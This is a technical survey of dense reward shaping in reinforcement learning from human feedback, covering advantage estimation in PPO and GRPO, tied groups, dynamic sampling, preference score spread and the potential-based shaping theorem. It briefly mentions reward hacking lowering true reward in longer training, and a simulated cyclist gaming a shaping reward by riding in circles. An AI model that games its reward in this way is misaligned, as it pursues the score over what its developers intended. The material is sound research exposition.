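# Dense reward shaping in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how its benefit depends on the training algorithm

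## How one score for a response becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained on the second model's scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to summaries and short continuations of stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended it to a wide range of instructions.

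Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually gives one number to a whole response, meaning all the text that the model generates for one prompt. A response may contain hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a single number does not show which of them deserve the credit. Dense reward shaping adds rewards for tokens, reasoning steps, conversational turns or partial success, so that the model has more to learn from. How much this helps depends on what the training algorithm already does with the single number. The two algorithms that matter most here are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

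### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary (50,257 entries in the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained), and draws one. Reinforcement learning has ready names for all this. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's distribution over next tokens is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Text is an unusually clean case, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, because the next state follows with certainty from the current one: it is the old text with the new token on the end. The log-probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is then a plain sum:

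$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Making a response more likely therefore means making its tokens more likely, and a training algorithm has to settle how hard to push each one. The policy gradient, which PPO and GRPO share, has this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, the gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes token $y_t$ more probable, and $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the total reward of the response. This is correct on average but very noisy, because a poor token in a response that happens to score well is made more probable along with the tokens around it. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. As long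 as the baseline does not depend on the token just drawn, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes much of the noise. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a sampled token or response did than the baseline.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of an update. The first difference reflects whether each token is treated as an action or the entire response is treated as a single action with a single reward. The InstructGPT paper describes its environment in the second way, although its PPO training works token by token. The whole-response view also explains why RLHF seldom discounts later rewards, although other reinforcement learning usually does. The score applies to the finished text, and Lambert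 sees no principled reason to give its early tokens less weight.

### Where the score comes from

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as such scores. So they showed people four candidate texts and asked for the best one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs.

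A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is usually a language model whose final layer gives way to one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training fits it to the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

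If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that labellers will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent will choose the higher-scoring response, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, which allowed the InstructGPT team to shift the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

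These scores are less precise than their fine gradations suggest. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of labellers correctly predicted the choices of a held-out group 69.6 per cent of the time. A score gap of 0.05 between two responses means only about a 51 per cent predicted chance that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one.

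### Payment at the last token, and a charge on every token

PPO needs a reward at each step, and the reward model supplies one number per response. The usual solution is blunt: pay the whole score at the last token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out the recipe, in which each token also carries a penalty for departing from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

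$$r_t=-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The log-ratios, summed over a response and averaged over many samples, equal that divergence. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, one of the values in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the reference gave it 0.25, the penalty is 0.05 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.035. If the model instead gives the token half the reference probability, it receives a bonus of the same size.

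Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for including the penalty. It keeps the model's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. In their style experiments, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty is still the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

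So a PPO run has a reward at every token, but only the last one reflects how good the response is. The others are KL penalties, which depend only on the two models' probabilities. A token that introduces an arithmetic error and a token that corrects one receive the same penalty if their probability ratios are the same. A practitioner can therefore judge how dense a reward is only after excluding the KL term.

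### Sparse in time and sparse in value

The phrase "sparse reward" has two meanings. A reward is sparse in time when it arrives only at the end of the response, and sparse in value when most sampled responses get the same score.

A preference reward model is sparse only in time. Its scores are real numbers, so two different responses almost never tie, even when both are bad. A verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as whether the final answer is correct, is sparse in both respects. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, trains models to use tools on mathematical problems and takes its reward from a rule-based verifier. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the check gives the other ninety-nine the same score, whether they went wrong in the last line or made no sense from the start.

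Sparsity in time and sparsity in value need different remedies. Moving part of a final score to earlier tokens helps with sparsity in time, but it does nothing for a batch in which every score is zero. Partial credit separates a nearly correct response from a nonsensical one, but if it also arrives only at the end, the model still has no indication of where it went wrong. The distinction also matters for interpreting the evidence, because much of the recent work on dense rewards uses tasks with checkable answers. A gain on such a task may come from reducing sparsity in value, a problem that a preference reward model does not have.

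### PPO: a forecast at every token

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples instead of throwing the batch away after one. The difficulty is that after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples, and further steps can carry it a long way off. PPO tracks the drift with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the old policy sampled it. Write $\bar\rho_t$ for the clipped ratio: the same number, except that anything below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ counts as the limit it has crossed. PPO then maximises the average, over all sampled tokens, of

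$$\min\big(\bar\rho_t A_t,\ \rho_t A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing for a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by a fifth, and for a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by a fifth. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the full gradient remains when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, and corrects it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, this objective averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. Those tests used small networks, but RLHF adopted the objective unchanged.

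The clipping limits how far a probability may move. It has no bearing on which tokens deserve to move, and that depends on the advantages, which in PPO come from a critic. The critic is a learned model that predicts, from a partial response, the reward still to come; write its prediction before token $t$ as $V_t$. Each token then produces a surprise:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the final $V$ is zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the present surprise and all later ones, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. Without discounting, the formula is

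$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

For example, suppose a four-token response ends with a reward of 1 and there is no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.25 before each of the first two tokens and 0.75 before each of the last two. According to the critic's predictions, the second token raised the expected reward by 0.5.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
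|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Surprise $\delta_t$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. This estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the critic is, but it is noisy. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage relies entirely on the critic, which reduces the noise but lets the critic's errors bias the estimate. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because more samples average out noise but don't remove bias.

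The table contains only one reward for the whole response, yet every token gets its own advantage, so PPO in effect has a dense signal built in. The 2015 paper also shows that GAE can be interpreted as a form of reward shaping, with the critic's prediction as the potential. A potential assigns a number to each partial response, and the algorithm adds the changes in that number to the reward.

The quality of that built-in signal depends on the critic, which has to learn from the same late rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) argues that a score on the last token alone may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Shen and colleagues make the stronger claim that critics are numerically unstable under the sparse or binary rewards typical of language-model training. The critic also adds memory and computation, since it is typically another model about as large as the one being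 trained.

### GRPO: a comparison within the group

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to do without the critic. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses, scores each one, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response receives this number, and the algorithm feeds it into PPO's clipped objective, averaging first over the tokens of each response and then over the group. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward, so it does not affect the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model, but GRPO has since been used mostly with verifiable rewards. Many of those later runs drop the KL term, including those in *AgentMath* (2025)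 and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*.

Take a group of four responses to a mathematical problem, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 and three times −0.25; their squares average 0.1875, whose square root, the population standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing gives an advantage of +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four, will give +1.5 and −0.5.)

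Suppose one of the wrong responses contains nine sound steps and an error in the tenth. All ten steps get an advantage of −0.58. But the same sound steps will tend to appear in correct responses too, where their advantage is positive, so the updates distinguish good steps from bad ones on average. GRPO therefore assigns credit within a response, but only statistically, and it needs many samples to do so.

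In a tied group, where all the responses receive the same reward, every deviation is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update except any KL term. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why implementations such as *AgentMath* add a small constant to the denominator. With a right-or-wrong check, ties are bound to be common on problems that are much too hard or much too easy for the model. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards tied groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full.

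Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the scale of the rewards. Suppose a preference reward model scores four responses 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0. The advantages are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as for one correct answer and three wrong ones. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that only about 52% of people would prefer the first response to any one of the others. Within a group, a difference in verifiable rewards always reflects a different result of the check, whereas a difference in learned preference scores may be little more than noise, and GRPO gives it just as much weight. Conclusions about GRPO from mathematics therefore do not automatically carry over to preference rewards.

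Dividing by the group's standard deviation also favours prompts on which nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, which Lambert describes as a bias. One success among 64 responses gets an advantage of +7.94, compared with +1.73 for one among four. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, removes this bias, but it also puts less weight on prompts with one rare success, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

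Extra reward is useful only if it adds something these calculations don't already provide. In PPO, it would need to carry information about a partial response that the critic could not have learned from final scores, or could not have learned soon enough. In GRPO, it might distinguish between tokens within a response, which a shared advantage cannot do, or between responses that received the same outcome reward. Otherwise, it may require extra work only to repeat what the algorithm's sampling and advantages would have produced without it.

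## Measuring sparsity and reducing it through sampling

A practitioner can measure how sparse a reward is before any training. To do this, they sample responses from the starting model on a few hundred of the training prompts, with as many responses per prompt as the run will use, and score them all with the reward. The scores show how much the algorithm could learn from that reward. The practitioner can also save the responses and score them with any candidate dense reward.

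### What to log

The most useful single measure of sparsity is the share of tied groups. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines its complement, the fraction of prompts whose group has a reward variance above zero, and the definition works for any reward, graded or not. All-wrong and all-correct groups need separate counts, because the total can stay at, say, 50% while the cause of the ties changes completely. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), all-wrong groups are common early in training, while the model is weak, and all-correct groups become more common as it improves.

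Ties are common. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only environment, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that 39% of a 7-billion-parameter model's groups were tied, and the share stayed around 40% over 60 rounds of training. In *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), Niu, He and colleagues trained on problems with checkable answers and found that more than 60% of groups were tied in the later stages.

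The log should also record the success rate for each prompt, because the average across prompts can be misleading. If a model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but every group is tied. For graded rewards, the log should record the standard deviation of rewards within each group instead.

A length limit can itself create sparsity, because a response that hits the limit has no final answer and is marked wrong however sound its reasoning was. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the algorithm of that name, reports that leaving such responses out of the loss raised a model's score from 30 to 36 on AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems. The DAPO team also rewrote its training problems so that every answer was an integer, since a parser can misread a correct fraction and mark it wrong. Working around either fault with a dense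 reward would take more work than fixing it directly.

### How often a group ties

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and samples $G$ responses independently. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$, and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of a tie is the sum:

$$P(\text{tie})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
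|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Eight failures in a row are thus weak evidence that a prompt is beyond the model, since they happen two times in three when $p=0.05$. To find problems that a small mathematics model always or never solves, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 responses per problem, enough to detect a 1% success rate 99.4% of the time. It found 190 such problems in the MATH benchmark. When the model trained on only those problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

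*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at low success rates, the average update comes entirely from rare mixed groups, so individual updates vary widely around that average. Two batches of the same size may contain very different amounts of information.

### Discarding ties and drawing again

DAPO's dynamic sampling is a loop around the generation step:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $G$ responses to each. DAPO's own runs used 512 prompts and 16 responses.
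2. Score every response.
3. Drop each group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and put the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer does not yet hold a full batch, return to step 1.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

The published ablation starts from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and adds one technique at a time. The first four changes raise the AIME score from 30 to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raises it to 50, the largest gain from any single step. However, on thirty problems, eight points equal only between two and three extra solutions, and the ablation doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help without the other four changes.

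A plot of accuracy against the number of updates leaves out the groups that were generated and then discarded. If a share $s$ of groups is tied, the algorithm generates $1/(1-s)$ groups for each one it keeps. With $G=8$, this is about three at $p=0.05$ and nearly thirteen at $p=0.01$. *DAPO* argues that the delay is small because, in a system that waits for every response to finish, a few very long responses determine the generation time and the extra responses are generated in parallel with them. It also reports that the model reached the same performance sooner. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the extra computation as heavy. Both may be right, depending on how much of the hardware would otherwise have been idle.

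Dynamic sampling fills each batch with mixed groups, but it yields no more of them per generated response than plain GRPO would. A fair test would therefore compare it with plain GRPO on a larger batch of prompts, after both have generated the same number of tokens.

The filter also changes which prompts the model trains on. With eight responses, a prompt at $p=0.5$ passes 99% of the time, while a prompt at $p=0.05$ passes only 34% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this confines training to a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems. Its method varies the number of responses per prompt so that hard prompts get more attempts.

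When a rare success does pass the filter, its advantage is too small. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) derives this bias for very hard prompts. If the advantage were calculated from the true value of $p$, say 0.05, a correct response would have a normalised advantage of $\sqrt{0.95/0.05}$, or 4.36. In a group of eight with one success, it is only $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, and further successes in the group lower it. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) addresses the same weakness by amplifying the advantages of correct responses on hard prompts, which adds fewer than thirty lines of code to DAPO.

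*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with eight responses per prompt required more computation and did not improve accuracy. But the filter the paper describes may remove the correct responses from a group and keep the poor ones, whereas DAPO's filter drops whole groups. The result is therefore weak evidence against DAPO's filter.

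### Larger groups and better-chosen prompts

Raising $G$ from 8 to 64 cuts the tie rate at $p=0.05$ from 66% to 4%, but requires eight times as many responses per prompt. With a fixed budget of 64 responses, eight prompts with eight responses each produce 2.7 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.96 for one prompt with 64 responses. The expected number of correct responses is 3.2 in both cases, and nearly all of them fall in mixed groups. The large group gives a steadier baseline and uses more of the incorrect responses, while the small groups cover more prompts.

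*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that both this split between prompts and responses and the learning rate can change which method of choosing prompts appears better. Group size also affects the size of the update. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for a group with a single success, this shrinks the advantages nearly threefold at $G=8$ and up to tenfold at 64 to 128. Anyone who changes the group size or the normalisation should therefore retune the learning rate before attributing a difference in results to better information.

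Choosing prompts before generation raises the yield of mixed groups. GRESO, which several of these papers use as a reference point, skips prompts that gave uninformative groups in recent passes through the data. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* trains an estimator alongside the model and keeps prompts with moderate predicted success. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports performance comparable to dynamic sampling with 31–34% as many responses. At the start of a run, when there is no history, *ThinkPrior* (2026) supplies difficulty estimates without sampling any responses. *Selective Rollout* instead acts during generation, stopping a group partway through if it predicts that the group will tie.

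The forecasts need not be very accurate. Many selectors aim for $p$ near 0.5, but with eight responses the chance of a mixed group is at least 94% anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Skipping a useful prompt is a worse error than keeping a useless one, because the useless prompt wastes only one group, while the useful prompt is lost for as long as the selector keeps skipping it. Niu and colleagues criticize GRESO for losing useful prompts this way.

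### Getting a signal from a tied group

If the model never solves a prompt, neither prompt selection nor a change in group size can make its responses differ in outcome reward. The case for a dense reward is clearest here, because another signal has to distinguish the responses. According to *RLVP* (2026), a dense signal helps GRPO when it adds variance within the group that the outcome reward lacks, in states the model can reach. A reward for partial progress therefore doesn't help on a task where the model never makes any progress.

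The saved responses can be used to test a candidate reward before training with it. If the candidate splits few of the groups that the outcome reward left tied, there is little point in training with it. Splitting many of them is weaker evidence in its favor, since random scores would split every group. The mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong responses, provide a second check. A candidate that often ranks wrong responses above correct ones in these groups is unlikely to do better among responses that are all wrong.

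*Reasoning Arena* obtains the missing judgement by comparing the responses in a tied group with one another. Niu and colleagues do something similar in their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). A ranking model orders the responses, and response $i$ with rank $k_i$ (1 is the best, $k_{\max}$ the worst) receives

$$s_i+\tau\tanh\!\Big(\frac{k_{\max}}{k_i}-1\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score from the correctness check and $\tau=0.1$. In a group of eight, the best response gains about 0.1 and the worst gains nothing, so a wrong response can never score higher than a correct one.

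The small bonuses become large if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, because they are the only source of variation in a tied group. RLRR therefore caps the advantage of a wrong response at +0.001 and prevents that of a correct response from falling below −0.001. As a result, training mostly pushes the model away from the worst answers when all are wrong and towards the best when all are correct.

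On eight mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9 with RLRR, 64.2 with DAPO and 62.9 with GRPO. DAPO therefore achieved 1.3 points of RLRR's 3.0-point gain over GRPO without a ranking model. On a 7-billion-parameter model with no earlier reasoning training, RLRR beat GRPO by 0.8 points. The ranking model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 25,000 examples. It is several times larger than the smallest model that Niu and colleagues trained with it.

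For groups in which every response is correct, a method that takes less compute is to append artificial responses with a reward of zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that adding one zero to eight correct responses gives each correct response an advantage of +0.33 and the artificial one −2.67. Adding eight zeros raises the advantage of each correct response to +0.97, and every further zero increases it. The paper warns that larger advantages do not improve performance. All eight correct responses get the same advantage, so the added zeros don't help identify the best one.

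### When failures outnumber successes

A mixed group on a hard prompt is usually lopsided. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, derive how often a response lands on each side of its group's average:

$$P(A_i>0)=p\,(1-p^{G-1}),\qquad P(A_i<0)=(1-p)\big(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big)$$

A response has a positive advantage when it is correct and at least one other is wrong, and a negative advantage when it is wrong and at least one other is correct. At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, the probabilities are 5% and 29%, so negative advantages are nearly six times as common as positive ones. Sana and colleagues argue that the many failures can outweigh the few successes and suppress reasoning that was partly useful.

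Their remedy, Hysteretic Policy Optimization (HPO), multiplies negative advantages by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It also drops the division by the standard deviation and divides the loss by the average response length in the batch, whereas GRPO divides by each response's own length. An adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, with a floor of 0.4.

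The argument from counting is weaker than it looks. In a group with one success in eight, the undivided advantages are +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure, so the seven failures together exactly cancel the success. The adaptive rule relies on the assumption that an average positive and an average negative response produce gradients of similar size, which is doubtful when one advantage is seven times the other. Sana and colleagues call the rule a heuristic. In effect, it tilts the update towards imitating successes.

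The tilt helped in the main experiment, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to diagnose faults in 5G networks. Adaptive HPO reached a reward of 0.84, against 0.73 for GRPO. A fixed $\alpha$ of 0.6 reached 0.83 and $\alpha=1$ only 0.72, so the other two changes do not explain the gain. Ignoring failures altogether gave 0.71, and responses shrank to an average of 16 tokens.

HPO had mixed results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.65 with HPO and 0.58 with GRPO after 1,000 updates. With a 3-billion-parameter model, HPO matched GRPO on the four-number version and fell slightly behind on the three-number version, 0.91 to 0.93. In the sparsest case, the smallest model early in training on the harder puzzle, HPO scored 0.17 and GRPO 0.19. HPO takes almost no effort to try before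 building a dense reward, but it cannot help with a group whose rewards are all tied.

### Preference scores: small differences in place of ties

When the reward is a learned preference score, exact ties are rare, so dynamic sampling discards almost nothing and the tie formula does not apply. A graded score also usually puts a fair number of responses on each side of the average, so there is no reason to expect more failures than successes. However, the scores in a group may be too close together to mean much. To detect this, it is useful to log the share of pairs within a group whose scores differ by less than 0.2. For such pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that labellers would split no more unevenly than 55 to 45.

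GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges such differences, including any noise in them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, with a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing this division raised win rates on two tests of general instruction-following and made the responses more varied. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

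*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in recommender systems, where the reward is the fraction of people who named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that only one person out of 40 named, it can receive the same advantage as a list with an item that all 40 named. One such run diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 in about 850 updates. A run with a different model and a length control trained normally, and the paper presents this amplification of small rewards as a worst case.

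Algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation of rewards within each group have the opposite problem, slow learning. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that a prompt's expected gradient approaches zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does, and that the same holds for PPO. Optimisers that rescale the gradient do not fix this because they rescale it for the whole batch, so a prompt with closely spaced rewards still contributes very little compared with the others.

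Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a lower bound on training time in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. As the reward variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound tenfold. The bound does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, which is how often it orders two responses correctly. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore still make training slow if its scores barely separate the responses that the language model is likely to write.

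The experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. A strong reward model stood in for human judgement, and the researchers trained five weaker reward models on its labels. They also built a sixth that ranked every pair of responses exactly as the strong model did, but with smaller differences between scores. After all scores were normalised to a common scale, the sixth model had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the weaker ones. Despite its perfect accuracy, it produced slower improvement as measured by the strong model.

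After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect. In the first couple of passes, training on some of the weaker reward models beat training on the strong model directly. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did with the strong model, and in some cases reward hacking could make it fall.

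GRPO would undo such a compression of the rewards because it divides by their standard deviation within each group. Low spread therefore tends to make PPO and RLOO slow and GRPO noisy. Splitting the same score among the tokens of a response would not fix either problem, because each response's total would stay the same, and so would the gaps between responses.

Another option is to keep only the order of the scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with the share of the group that the response equals or beats, then subtracts the average of these shares. Scores of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0 become 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. The resulting advantages are +0.19 for the first response and −0.06 for each of the others, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO.

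The method, GPRS, was tested on summaries and dialogue. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with one from the model before reinforcement learning. On summaries, an 8-billion-parameter model won 59.6% of the comparisons with GPRS and 52.5% with GRPO; on dialogue, it won 65.7% and 55.1%. GRPO's results varied widely as the reward model's size changed from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while GPRS's stayed fairly steady. GRPO's responses grew longer and more repetitive as their scores rose. On mathematics, where the reward is a reliable check, the two methods scored almost the same, at 47.4 and 47.0.

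Ranks limit the influence of an outlying score, but they do not remove noise. Four responses that score 2.03, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00 get the same advantages under GPRS as four that score 8, 6, 4 and 2. If the reward model puts two responses in the wrong order, the update favors the worse one under either method. *GRRM* (2026) examines this dependence on the reward model's ordering for machine translation.

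Niu and colleagues separated the effect of using ranks from the effect of using a better reward model. On a benchmark of writing tasks, converting the scores of two existing reward models into ranks raised the results from 72.9 to 73.6 and from 73.1 to 74.7. Replacing those models with one trained to rank several responses side by side raised the result to 81.3.

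## Adding reward without changing which responses are best

A dense reward can break a tie or distinguish one token from another, but it can also change which response earns the most. In a well-known experiment, a simulated cyclist that received a small reward for moving towards its goal learned to ride in circles because it collected the reward on every lap. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced such bugs to rewards of the wrong form and proved that rewards of another form leave the best behaviour unchanged.

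### The shaping theorem

The safe form pays out changes in a potential $\Phi$, the number assigned to each partial response. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the text before token $t$, so that $s_1$ is the prompt alone and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished response. The extra reward for token $t$ is

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A cyclist paid in this way loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in, so without discounting a full circle earns nothing. RLHF seldom discounts, and $\gamma=1$ from here on unless stated otherwise.

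To prove the theorem in this case, add up the extra rewards over a whole response:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t=\big[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\big[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots+\big[\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_T)\big]=\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If finished responses have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, which depends only on the prompt. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, which preserves the differences between responses and the ranking of policies.

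For example, take two three-token responses to one prompt. Response A earns an outcome reward of 1 and response B earns 0.

| | Prompt | After token 1 | After token 2 | Finished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: potential | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| A: extra reward | | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| B: potential | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | |
| B: extra reward | | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

With the outcome reward included, A earns 0.8 and B earns −0.2, still 1 apart. The potential badly overestimated B, at 0.8 just before B failed, but the negative reward on the last token cancelled everything the earlier tokens had received.

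This tolerance of errors makes easily obtained potentials attractive. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a potential for simulated robots on the judgements of small vision-language models, and argue that wrong judgements can only reduce the gain in learning speed. The theorem does not establish this, because it concerns which policy is best, not how fast training finds it. A misleading potential can make learning slower than no shaping. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, cite an experiment in which shaping with the value function of a different policy did harm.

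Zeng and colleagues also overstate the theorem by restating it with "if and only if", which implies that every safe change to a reward must take this form. The original result is only that any other form may be unsafe unless more is known about the environment. For text, much more is known, because state transitions are deterministic and the reward model scores only finished responses. This allows a second safe method, redistribution, which splits the existing score.

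### Why a finished response must have a potential of zero

The 1999 paper did not settle what potential a final state should have. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the guarantee depends on this value. In its example, an agent starts in a state with zero potential and chooses between two final states, with no discounting. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second, so the worse choice now has the higher total. An earlier proposal, to cancel the extra reward only on the last step, fails because the same difference in potential can arise one step sooner. Setting the potential of every final state to zero preserves the guarantee.

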